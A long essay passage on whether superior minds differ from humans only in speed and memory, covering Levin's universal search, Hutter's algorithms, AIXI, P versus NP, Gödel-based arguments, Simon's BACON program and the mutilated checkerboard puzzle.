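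Husfeldt's point about hard problems depends partly on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It implies that for some problems whose solutions are easy to check, no method finds solutions quickly in every case. Häggström thinks the conjecture is probably true but doesn't see why a superintelligence would need to solve such problems quickly in every case. For example, Gwern reports that people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities in the traveling salesman problem, and that by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. Gwern also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as saying that robots would only need better "imperfect heuristics" than the ones evolution gave us.

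Husfeldt and Häggström also disagreed about copying brains. Bostrom had written that once people can automatically simulate small pieces of brain tissue, the rest is a matter of scaling up. Husfeldt objected that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström answered that simulating a brain is more like copying than searching, so the work should grow roughly in proportion to the brain's size. A commenter on Häggström's blog noted that copying requires an original. Copying could reproduce a human mind without anyone understanding how it works, but nobody has a superior mind to copy.

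Husfeldt was skeptical of machine learning, but it is now the basis of the most capable AI systems. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls that he was skeptical too, and changed his mind during the pandemic when he saw the evidence. He describes the progress as almost entirely empirical. This fits Häggström's position better than Husfeldt's, because researchers evidently made progress without a theory of why their methods worked, though it doesn't show how much more progress they can make this way.

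### Telling quality from speed

Structure helps only a searcher who knows how to use it, and a better way of searching can be hard to classify as a gain in speed or in quality. A member of the reading group gave the example of replacing an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes about n log n. This looks like a gain in speed, but if a mind used the new algorithm to search through possible designs, plans or theorems, an onlooker might notice only that its ideas had improved and call that a gain in quality.

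People can also mistake a difference in quantity for one in quality. An experimenter can often lower the error rate, which looks like an improvement in quality, just by running more trials. The same commenter mentioned clinical trials with a more sophisticated statistical design, which seem better in quality even though a conventional design can produce equally valid results with more trials.

Another member suggested looking at many tasks at once. A computer that becomes 10 percent faster does every task 10 percent faster, whereas an improvement in quality can sharply reduce the time for some tasks without changing it for others. The member gave the example of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, and getting within 15 percent of the best result. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that guarantees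 at least 87.8 percent of the maximum on average, whereas earlier fast methods guaranteed only about half. The new method greatly helped anyone who needed a guarantee of 85 percent but made no difference to those who needed only half.

A single comparison can easily mislead. The table shows how long the two algorithms in the first example would take on a computer that does a million steps a second, and how long the old algorithm would take on a computer 100 times as fast.

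| Problem size n | Old algorithm (n²) | Old algorithm, faster computer | New algorithm (n log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 2.8 hours | 20 seconds |
| 1,000,000,000 | 32,000 years | 320 years | 8.3 hours |

Someone who timed only problems of size 1,000 could not tell the better algorithm from the faster computer, but the difference is obvious on larger problems. To tell quality from speed, researchers would therefore have to time two minds on problems of many sizes and several kinds. A constant ratio between their times suggests a difference in speed, while a ratio that grows or fluctuates suggests different procedures. It would also help to give the slower mind much more time. If its answers still level off below those of the faster mind, speed isn't the explanation.

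*Superintelligence 5* listed separating the quality of intelligence from its speed as a project for future research. One obstacle is that nobody can count the steps a brain takes. Another is that the two minds being compared would need similar knowledge at the start, as Chollet insists, because one may have learned the better procedure at school.

One mind may solve a problem faster because it happened upon a better procedure by luck, so even a clear difference in procedures would not show which mind is better at finding them. Researchers could test this by teaching the faster mind's procedure to the slower one, giving both a new kind of problem, and repeating the process. If the slower mind catches up after each lesson but falls behind again on each new kind of problem, the faster mind's advantage is in discovery.

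## What it costs to find a program by mechanical search

A person with pencil and paper can execute any program, including one that goes through all possible programs, tests what they produce, and keeps one that works. Someone who thinks that only speed and memory separate minds can therefore argue, correctly, that discovery is just more execution. This leaves open how long the search would take, which mathematicians have known how to work out, at least roughly, since the 1970s.

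### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin announced in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that a single algorithm solves every problem whose proposed answers a computer can quickly check, and does so about as fast as any algorithm can. The announcement is one sentence in a very short paper, which gives no proof. Levin later recalled in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem* that Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract. Levin published it because he was in trouble with the Communist authorities, and friends advised him to print everything he had while he still could.

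The method runs every possible program at once but gives longer programs less time. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s, and a program of l bits gets 2^−l of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves the share. The shares never add up to more than the whole because the language is designed so that no program is the beginning of another. Whenever a program prints an answer, the checker tests it, and the search stops at the first correct one. Programs that run forever without printing anything can't stop the others from running, because they never get more than their share.

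Suppose a tiny language has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111. They get a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the time. If 110 is the one that works, and it needs five steps including the check, it will finish by step 40, because it gets one step in eight. In general, if the program that works has l bits and takes time t, including the check, then

total time × 2^−l = t, so total time = 2^l × t.

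The search may end sooner if some other program produces a correct answer first.

Running every program at once takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep all the half-finished calculations. Ray Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, describes a version that needs less. The searcher picks a small time limit T, runs each program of length l in turn for up to T × 2^−l, and doubles T if none works. This takes a few times as long, but the same memory can be erased and reused for each program.

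The table shows what the search costs when the program that works takes one second on an ordinary computer.

| Length of program | Ordinary computer | Computer a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 bits | 12 days | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 34 years | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37 billion years | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10^22 years | 4 × 10^16 years |

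Finding the 100-bit program takes about 10^30 seconds on the ordinary computer, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only 12 or 13 characters of ordinary text, shorter than the "Hello, world!" line in Husfeldt's library, which has 161 bits.

Turing had seen the difficulty in 1948. He treated a program as a number, as he had in 1936, and estimated that the number to be found was between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000. Programs in that range are a thousand to a million bits long, so even the low end is far beyond the last row of the table.

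Guessing part of the answer doesn't reduce the average effort of a search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider a searcher who wants a string of n bits, guesses the first k, and tries every possibility for the rest. This takes 2^(n−k) trials, but the guess is right only once in 2^k attempts, so the average effort is still about 2^n trials. They therefore measure the time of a method that involves chance by dividing the length of a successful run by its probability.

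### Trading speed for insight

On a computer that is s times as fast, the search takes

2^l × t / s = 2^(l − log₂ s) × t.

Using a computer a million times as fast therefore reduces search time by about as much as shortening the program by 20 bits, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. In the table, the fast computer finds a 40-bit program in about the time the ordinary one needs to find a 20-bit program. A single concept that shortens the program by 20 bits would speed up the search on the ordinary computer by about as much.

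Faster computers help very little, because each additional bit of program length requires doubling the speed again. A billion computers, each a billion times as fast as the ordinary one, could find programs only about 60 bits longer in the same time, and would still need about 40,000 years to find the 100-bit program.

Levin uses the same rate to measure how hard an answer is to find. For each program that produces the answer, he adds the program's length to the logarithm of its running time, then takes the smallest total. An 80-bit program that runs for a million steps is about as hard to find as a 100-bit program that runs for one step. By this measure, a short proof can be much harder to find than a long one. The measure also applies to single problems, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's last theorem.

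Solomonoff had been using an equivalent quantity before he met Levin. He divided the time needed to test a solution by the probability the searcher assigns it in advance, although he had no proof that any search could be that fast. Grace Solomonoff quotes him in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* as explaining that he called it "conceptual jump size" by analogy with human problem solving. In one of his examples, a solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10^−16, or about 53 bits. Finding it takes more than 300 years. If the searcher learns a language in which the solution is half as long, its probability rises to 10^−8, and the same computer finds it in 100 seconds.

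But if the searcher must find the concept during the same search, the concept's definition adds bits to the program. The large savings come from finding concepts one at a time. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit parts, and a checker can test each candidate for a part in one second, without the other parts. Then each part takes 12 days to find, and the whole program takes about two months instead of 4 × 10^22 years, because the search times for the parts add up instead of multiplying.

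Solomonoff wanted a teacher to educate machines by taking a hard problem with a known solution, dividing the solution into simpler functions, and setting a problem for each, starting with the easiest. One program based on Levin's search kept the code that had worked on earlier tasks and learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with any number of disks.

But a teacher must already know the solution to divide it up. For problems that nobody has solved, Solomonoff's nephew Alex suggested running short searches on every available bit of data and learning from whatever regularities turned up. He expected this to be very slow. Much of what we call insight may therefore be seeing how to divide a problem into parts we can check separately.

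### Whose language makes the answer short

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a language has 16 instructions, so that each takes 4 bits, and the target program has 25 instructions, or 100 bits. Suppose also that one sequence of six instructions occurs three times in the program. Adding a single instruction for that sequence to the language shortens the program to 10 instructions. Each now takes slightly more than 4 bits, since there are 17 to choose from, but the whole program is only about 41 bits long, and the search for it is about 6 × 10^17 times as fast.

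The knowledge built into the new instruction helps with problems it fits, but it slows the search for programs that don't use the instruction. Such a program, if it has 25 instructions, grows from 100 bits to about 102 and takes between four and five times as long to find.

The choice of programming language can greatly affect how long a search takes. A translator can turn programs in one universal language into programs in another, so lengths in the two languages differ by no more than the length of the translator, however long the programs are. Theorists often disregard the choice of language for this reason, and it matters little when measuring the complexity of a long text. But a 100-bit translator can multiply the time of a search by 10^30.

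Solomonoff saw the dependence on language as an advantage because it lets people put what they know into the system. He compared the machine to an infant, whose body is prepared to breathe air and whose brain is prepared for whatever human language it hears. Each problem the machine solves, or fails to solve, changes its language for the next one.

Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from such experience equals the number of bits of information that the past data and the solution share. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 60 given the past data, the data and the solution share 40 bits, and the search can be about a trillion times as fast. They also prove that the complexity of the process that generated the data limits the speed-up, so studying more data from a very simple process soon stops helping.

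On this account, a searcher is better if the answer is short in its language. This is the clearest sense in which one mind could be better at discovery than another with the same speed and memory. But it doesn't distinguish a clever searcher from a well-informed one. Chollet would count the bits saved as prior knowledge and judge a searcher by how quickly it improves its own language.

Levin suspects that people have a very good language for guessing. He argues that our brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet we prove Fermat's last theorem, so we must have a built-in way of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal. The language can't be wasteful, since every wasted bit doubles the search time. He also notes that people mostly agree about what is neat and cumbersome. If he is right, and the human language wastes hardly any bits, other minds could not have a large advantage on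 checkable problems in general, apart from better hardware and more knowledge. This would strongly support Deutsch. But Levin admits that it is only a feeling, and people might agree about what is neat because they share the same bad habits.

He also poses the open question of whether the hardest search problems of this type have an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite set of cases. No algorithm can beat universal search by more than a constant factor, but nobody knows whether that constant has to be large.

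### Proofs in place of a checker

Levin's search depends on a fast checker. If checking an answer takes a year of laboratory work, a search for even a 20-bit program could take a million years. Without a checker, the search would produce endless outputs and nobody could tell which to keep. A faulty checker can accept the wrong program. If it tests a multiplication method on only ten examples, a program that has stored the ten answers will pass. Achille and Soatto's theorems assume a checker, a setting they call narrow because most practical problems also require learning from uncertain data.

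For some problems, checking an answer takes about as long as working it out. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers, or matrices. Levin's search is of no use here, so Hutter designed an algorithm that searches through proofs instead. It starts with a program that is known to be correct but may be very slow, and divides its time among three jobs:

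- It spends a tenth of the time going through all possible proofs. When one shows that some other program always gives the same answers within a certain time, it adds that program to a list.
- It spends another tenth calculating how long each program on the list could take on the problem at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 percent running whichever program currently has the best time limit, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on.

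Let p be any program that provably solves the problem within time t. Hutter proved that his algorithm takes at most

5t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c,

where d and c don't depend on the size of the problem. On large enough problems, it is therefore only about five times as slow as the fastest program with such a proof, as long as its time limit is easy to calculate. Nobody has to know the program or the proof beforehand.

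This is about as favorable to the speed-and-memory view as a theorem could be. Someone who followed one fixed list of instructions would eventually keep up with every provably good method. But the constant c is enormous, because it includes the search for the proof. If the shortest suitable proof has 1,000 bits, about as many as two lines of text, c is more than 10^302 steps. Most of c is time spent on discovery, while 5t is time spent on execution. The algorithm can also store the programs it finds, so it has to discover each one only once.

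Hutter's algorithm is guaranteed to keep up with any matrix multiplication method that has a suitable proof, once the matrices are large enough. In 2002, Hutter remarked that nobody knew whether two n-by-n matrices could be multiplied in about n² log n steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps and then proved that no method has a smaller exponent, which rules out n² log n. Despite the guarantee, running Hutter's algorithm since 2002 would have brought nobody closer to learning what OpenAI's method was.

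Hutter's algorithm is short, so among the programs that provably solve a problem, one of the shortest is also one of the fastest on large inputs. A program's speed on very large inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much insight it contains, since it may contain only instructions for searching.

Hutter considers only programs with proofs because of a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs, another is much faster than that, and so on forever. No mechanical procedure can generate the whole series of improvements. This supports the view that there may always be better procedures to find, and that no single search will find them all. But Blum constructed his problems to have this property, so his theorem doesn't show that multiplication,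 or anything else people want to do, has it too.

### Predictions in place of a checker

When neither a checker nor a proof is available, a searcher can look for programs that fit past observations and use them to predict what comes next. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* uses the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 as an example. Solomonoff's ideal method considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives each a weight of 2^−l, where l is the program's length in bits. If a 50-bit program predicts 13 and a 60-bit program predicts 20, the first has 1,024 times the weight. Further observations eliminate the programs that predicted them wrongly. The method would require infinite computing power, because it considers all possible programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever print anything.

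AIXI is Hutter's design for an ideal agent that makes its decisions with this method. It considers every course of action, predicts the rewards each would bring, and chooses the best. It would achieve the maximum score on his measure of intelligence. Hutter also described a limited version that does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per decision. Its own computing time is on the order of 2^l × t. To guarantee a match with an agent that has a 1,000-bit program, it might need 10^301 times as long as that agent.

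AIXI supports the speed-and-memory view in the extreme case, because an agent with unlimited computation needs no talent for finding procedures. Achille and Soatto prove something similar for checkable problems. A solver with no time penalty can succeed by brute force without learning anything, and they compare it to a savant. When time is penalized, a solver that saves time must have learned at least as many bits as the logarithm of the speed-up. They conclude that researchers should measure intelligence by successes per unit of time or computation, since a machine with enough hardware could otherwise score perfectly without any insight.

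### Averaging over every possible problem

Some people doubt that one searcher can be better than another in general, and cite the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that each of three boxes contains either a 0 or a 1, and someone opens them one at a time to find a 1. Across the eight possible arrangements, no order of opening the boxes is better than another. Whatever the order, four arrangements have a 1 in the first box opened, two have their first 1 in the second, and one has its only 1 in the third. The remaining arrangement contains no 1.

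If the searcher knows that a 0 never comes after a 1, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are left. Opening the last box first succeeds immediately in three of these four cases, while starting with the first box does so in only one. The theorem no longer applies because the problems have a structure that the searcher can use.

Chollet cited the theorem in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, where he argued that AI could not rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. Aaronson, in *Quickies*, objected that the theorem is trivial because nobody can beat brute force on random instances of a problem. He called citing it to draw useful conclusions about the limits of AI "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility.

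Aaronson is right. A typical random problem is like a version of Husfeldt's library without any structure, and people couldn't solve it efficiently either. The theorem rules out a searcher that is better at everything, but a superior mind would only have to be better in the world we live in. The theorem is also why the extra instruction in the 16-instruction language makes other programs slightly harder to find.

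### Finding and checking

Levin's 1973 paper is better known for showing that six search problems are universal, meaning that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Stephen Cook and Richard Karp made similar discoveries in North America. The P versus NP question is whether such a fast method exists. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly.

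Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a computer has to look at 44,850 pairs, which takes almost no time. Finding such a group is much harder, because even among 1,000 people there are more than 10^263 possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some solutions really are much harder to find than to check.

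Suppose P = NP, and some unknown program of l bits solves every case of the Facebook problem in n³ steps. Then Levin's search finds a group, whenever one exists, in about 2^l × n³ steps. We would already have an algorithm that counts as fast by the theorists' definition, because 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But 2^l could be so large that the algorithm is useless in practice. Basu and Sabin (2026) likewise point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof that P = NP wouldn't necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

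Aaronson has argued that if P = NP, creative leaps would have no special value, because there would be no fundamental gap between recognizing a solution and finding one. Anyone who could follow a proof would be able to find it as well as a great mathematician, and anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be able to compose like Mozart. The argument is convincing for proofs, which a computer can check line by line, provided that the method for finding them is fast in practice as well as in theory. It is weaker for symphonies, because nobody has written a program that recognizes a great one.

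If P ≠ NP, discovering an algorithm can take much longer than executing it. But Gwern quotes Aaronson as saying that the question has no bearing on how humans and machines differ, since P ≠ NP would plausibly limit both.

The question was still open in early December 2026, though researchers had just settled a related one. On 23 November the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result with two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

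Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this problem a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Basu and Sabin quote him as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, but Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

### Whether the difference is only time

Defenders of the speed-and-memory view can accept all these figures, which measure time, and reply that they never denied that one mind might take longer than another. This reply assumes that once we know something is computable, how efficiently we can compute it is only a practical matter. Aaronson (2011) opposes that assumption in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

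We can judge the reply by converting bits into speed. If a superior mind's advantage on some problem is 20 bits, a computer a million times as fast makes up for it, and it is reasonable to call this a difference in speed. If the advantage is 200 bits, the slower searcher needs a computer 10^60 times as fast. Nobody knows how to build one, but a few lines of explanation from the other mind might be enough. Calling this a difference in speed would imply that the computer in Deutsch's washing machine differs from Karatsuba only in speed. It also hides the only practical way to remove the difference, which is for the other mind to explain what it knows.

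Levin's and Hutter's theorems therefore support the claim that people could in principle find any checkable or provable method, but the computing time these searches need undermines the claim that only speed and memory matter. The theorems don't refute Deutsch's own position, because he doesn't rely on blind search. They also don't show that any mind has a 200-bit advantage over the best human thinkers. Whether any mind does depends on how people come up with ideas and on how much shorter the answers could be in another mind's language.

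## Whether insight is a kind of search

The demands of search described above apply to people only if people find ideas by searching. Some philosophers and mathematicians say that discovery follows no procedure at all. If they are right, the fourth premise of the speed-and-memory view is false, and no program could do what Karatsuba did, however well it searched.

### Lovelace's objection

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it could execute a known analysis but not discover a new one, because it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

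Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could do more, which isn't the same as having evidence that they couldn't. Babbage's engine was universal, so if any computer can originate something, the engine could have too, given the right program and enough storage and speed. Like the argument about Deutsch's washing machine, this doesn't show that a program for originating things exists.

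Turing considered the claim that a machine can never do anything new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught or from following well-known principles. To the claim that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. Surprise is a poor test of originality, though, because a pocket calculator can surprise someone who has guessed a sum wrongly without originating anything.

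Turing argued that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. They therefore see no merit in merely working out consequences. Karatsuba's multiplication method follows from rules of arithmetic that people had used for centuries, but nobody before him had drawn that consequence.

In a BBC talk in 1951, Turing returned to Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. If a machine's program led it to do something interesting that we had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that the result was implicit in the program and the originality all ours. That second view would also give teachers the credit for whatever their pupils discover. It seems fairer to ask how much of the answer the programmers put in. They can't have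 put in a result that nobody knew, such as the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026.

### Rules for testing ideas

The philosopher Karl Popper published *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery by Karl Popper*, a summary of the book, describes its central problem as how to distinguish science from everything else. Popper's answer was that a scientific theory forbids some observations, and scientists try to refute it by looking for them. He held that there is no logical method of having new ideas, and he left the question of how people think of theories to psychologists. Deutsch takes his account of guessing and criticism from Popper, but he thinks a program does the guessing.

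The philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued in a 1966 textbook that no general set of rules could derive theories mechanically from data, because theories often contain concepts that the data don't. For example, someone who only rearranges measurements of chemicals' weights will never arrive at the concept of an atom.

Hempel allowed an exception for simple cases. If we measure the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a mechanical rule can draw a curve through the points, and the curve is a hypothesis. But this hypothesis contains no new concepts, and somebody had to suspect that temperature affected the rod's length before deciding to measure it.

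Hempel's claim is too strong if it covers every possible procedure. A program can define terms beyond those used to record the data. Solomonoff's ideal method considers all programs, including those that explain the weights of chemicals by tracking invisible particles. Popper and Hempel are right that no known rule leads quickly and reliably from data to good theories. But a procedure for discovery need not be quick or reliable, as Deutsch also allows when he objects to calling intelligence an algorithm.

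### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, went further and tried to prove that mathematical insight is not computable. They started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that some program F prints exactly the mathematical statements that human mathematicians could ever establish.
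2. Gödel showed how to construct from F a statement G that in effect says "F never prints this statement".
3. If F printed G, then G would be false. So if F prints only truths, it never prints G, which makes G true.
4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that F never prints, which contradicts the first step. So no such program exists.

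The standard objection is to the fourth step. The reasoning shows only that G is true if F makes no mistakes. Gödel needed only the weaker assumption that F is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. To conclude that G is true without this condition, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, and F by assumption represents their own judgment. Nobody knows that human mathematicians are consistent, and some evidence suggests they aren't. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that turned out in 1902 to contain a contradiction. A program can also prove that G is true if F is consistent, so the mathematician has no advantage.

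Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their errors, so the argument should concern only results they regard as beyond doubt. But programs can correct errors too, and mathematicians would still have to know that everything they regard as beyond doubt is consistent.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas could not assert it without contradicting himself, though everyone else could see that it was true. It would be absurd to conclude that everyone else had a faculty of insight that Lucas lacked.

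Turing discussed an argument of this kind in 1950 and noted that people had stated, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also thought that we make too many mistakes ourselves to be very pleased when a machine fails, and that we can outdo only one machine at a time this way. If we add G to what F prints, the new program can print G, but there is a similar statement that it can't print. Since a program can write out G mechanically when given F, finding these statements isn't a good example of insight.

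Turing also distinguished a machine's errors of functioning, such as a blown valve, from its errors of conclusion. A machine that generalizes from experience will sometimes reach false conclusions even when every part works. In his sample conversation, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Gödel's theorem limits programs that never contradict themselves, and a program that thought like a person would probably contradict itself sometimes.

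### Heuristic search

In the mid-1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing programs to explain how people solve problems. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell compare the scientist to someone watching a magician pull a rabbit from a hat. The spectator can enjoy the mystery or try to find out how the trick works.

Their explanation was heuristic search. A problem has a starting position, a goal, and a set of permitted moves, which together define a space of positions to explore. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which moves to try. It doesn't guarantee success, but it can make the search much shorter.

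In *What makes an insight problem?*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003) studied a puzzle small enough to measure this effect. Six coins lie in two offset rows of three, and the solver has to form them into a ring in three moves. Each move slides one coin, without disturbing the others, to a place where it touches exactly two of them. Only two of the 7,426 legal three-move sequences produce the ring. Someone moving at random would succeed about once in 6,700 attempts.

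People instead tend to use a heuristic called hill climbing, which means choosing moves that visibly bring them closer to the goal. Four of the coins are already in positions that fit a ring, so people look for a move that puts a fifth in place. Such moves exist, but they trap another coin and make the puzzle impossible to finish. Solvers who notice this have to settle for a first move that leaves four coins in place. There are nine of these, ignoring mirror images, and one is correct. Three second moves then look like progress, one of them correct, and only one third move does. The chance of success is now about

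1/9 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/27,

roughly 250 times as good as moving at random. The participants' performance followed these predictions. The same heuristic first led them into a trap and then, once they relaxed it, greatly reduced the search.

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that scientists work in the same way as other problem solvers, so discovery doesn't need a separate theory. In his view, they search through possible theories, experiments, instruments, problems and representations. He equated insight with recognition, the familiar process of seeing a pattern and remembering what goes with it.

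### Kepler's third law in three steps

Simon's best-known evidence was BACON, a program that he developed with Pat Langley and others to find laws in numerical data. It used rules such as these:

- If two quantities increase together, consider their ratio.
- If one increases as the other decreases, consider their product.
- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.

The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law. D is a planet's average distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to orbit once, with both set to 1 for the earth.

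| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) increase together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio decreases as D increases, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That increases as D/P decreases, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

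No step is mysterious, and the program doesn't contain the law in advance. Simon concluded that processes like these are enough to make the discovery and may explain how Kepler succeeded.

### Where the columns came from

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that BACON's programmers had already done the hard part by giving the program two columns of numbers they knew to be the right ones. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them. In 1596 he tried to explain the distances of the planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, inside one another, and he didn't find his third law until 1618.

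Little work remained. Someone with the two columns and no heuristics could find the law by trying D^a/P^b for every a and b from 1 to 3, which is only nine combinations.

Simon and Yulin Qin later gave 14 people the numbers without saying what they represented, and four found the law. Simon could fairly take this as evidence that ordinary problem solving is enough once a person has the data. But the result also supports his critics, because if four of 14 people could match Kepler when they had the right columns, much of Kepler's achievement must have been in arriving at those columns.

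Chalmers and his colleagues didn't think a separate program could supply the columns of data for one like BACON. They argued that people decide what is relevant while they are thinking about a problem, and that each change in their thinking can change what they notice. Hempel's copper rod is a simple example, since the decision to record temperature already contains part of the hypothesis.

The philosopher Mario Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, adds that the programs of Simon's group inferred famous laws but found no new ones, so they are not really discovery machines. Simon defended the programs by saying that they started from "essentially the same initial conditions" as the scientists, which his critics deny.

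Simon also tested his theory on his own work, and the weakest point is again a change of representation. He had been struck by a regularity in books. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. These fractions are 1/(1 × 2), 1/(2 × 3) and 1/(3 × 4), so the share of words that occur i times is

f(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)).

BACON might have found that formula. To explain it, Simon pictured a cascade of pools, each filled from the one above and draining into the one below. Every time an author reuses a word that has occurred k times, the word moves from pool k to pool k + 1. The levels stay constant if the probability that the next word comes from a given pool has a certain form, which Simon interpreted as a tendency to reuse words in proportion to how often they have already occurred.

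Simon couldn't say where the cascade came from. He admitted that his hands were "waving wildly" and that his theory still had to account for it, though he saw "no magic and no mystery" in the story as a whole. Three other people had independently published closely related models, one as early as 1924. This suggests that anyone with the right training could have had the idea, but it doesn't explain how any of them did.

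### The mutilated checkerboard

A puzzle posed by the philosopher Max Black in 1946 shows how much work a change of representation can save. An 8 by 8 board is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighboring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the whole board?

Placing 30 dominoes is easy. The six full rows take four each, which makes 24, and the two rows of seven squares take three each. This leaves one empty square at the top and one at the bottom. Other arrangements leave two other squares empty, and after a while a person begins to suspect the puzzle has no solution. There are too many arrangements to try by hand, since even the complete board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways. Craig Kaplan and Simon, who studied the puzzle in 1990, mention a graduate student who worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving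 it.

A computer can check every possibility on a board of this size, but exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the board grows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. Logicians later showed that in resolution, a standard method of mechanical proof, the length of the shortest proof for McCarthy's version grows exponentially with the width of the board.

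Now suppose the squares are colored like a checkerboard. Opposite corners have the same color, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, which makes the covering impossible. The argument is just as short for a 100 by 100 board, where the counts are 5,000 and 4,998.

The colors add no information about the puzzle, since anyone can work out a square's color by checking whether its row and column numbers add up to an even number. Simon and his colleague Jill Larkin had explained how a representation that adds no information can still matter. Two representations may contain the same information, but an inference that takes little work in one can take a great deal in the other.

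The mathematician Shmuel Winograd solved the puzzle without counting colors, using only whether numbers are odd or even. The top row has seven squares, and its horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. These leave an odd number of the second row's eight squares uncovered, so an odd number must extend from there into the third row, and the same holds for all seven pairs of neighboring rows. The total number of vertical dominoes is the sum of seven odd numbers, so it is odd. The same argument by columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total number of dominoes would therefore have to be even, but covering the board takes 31.

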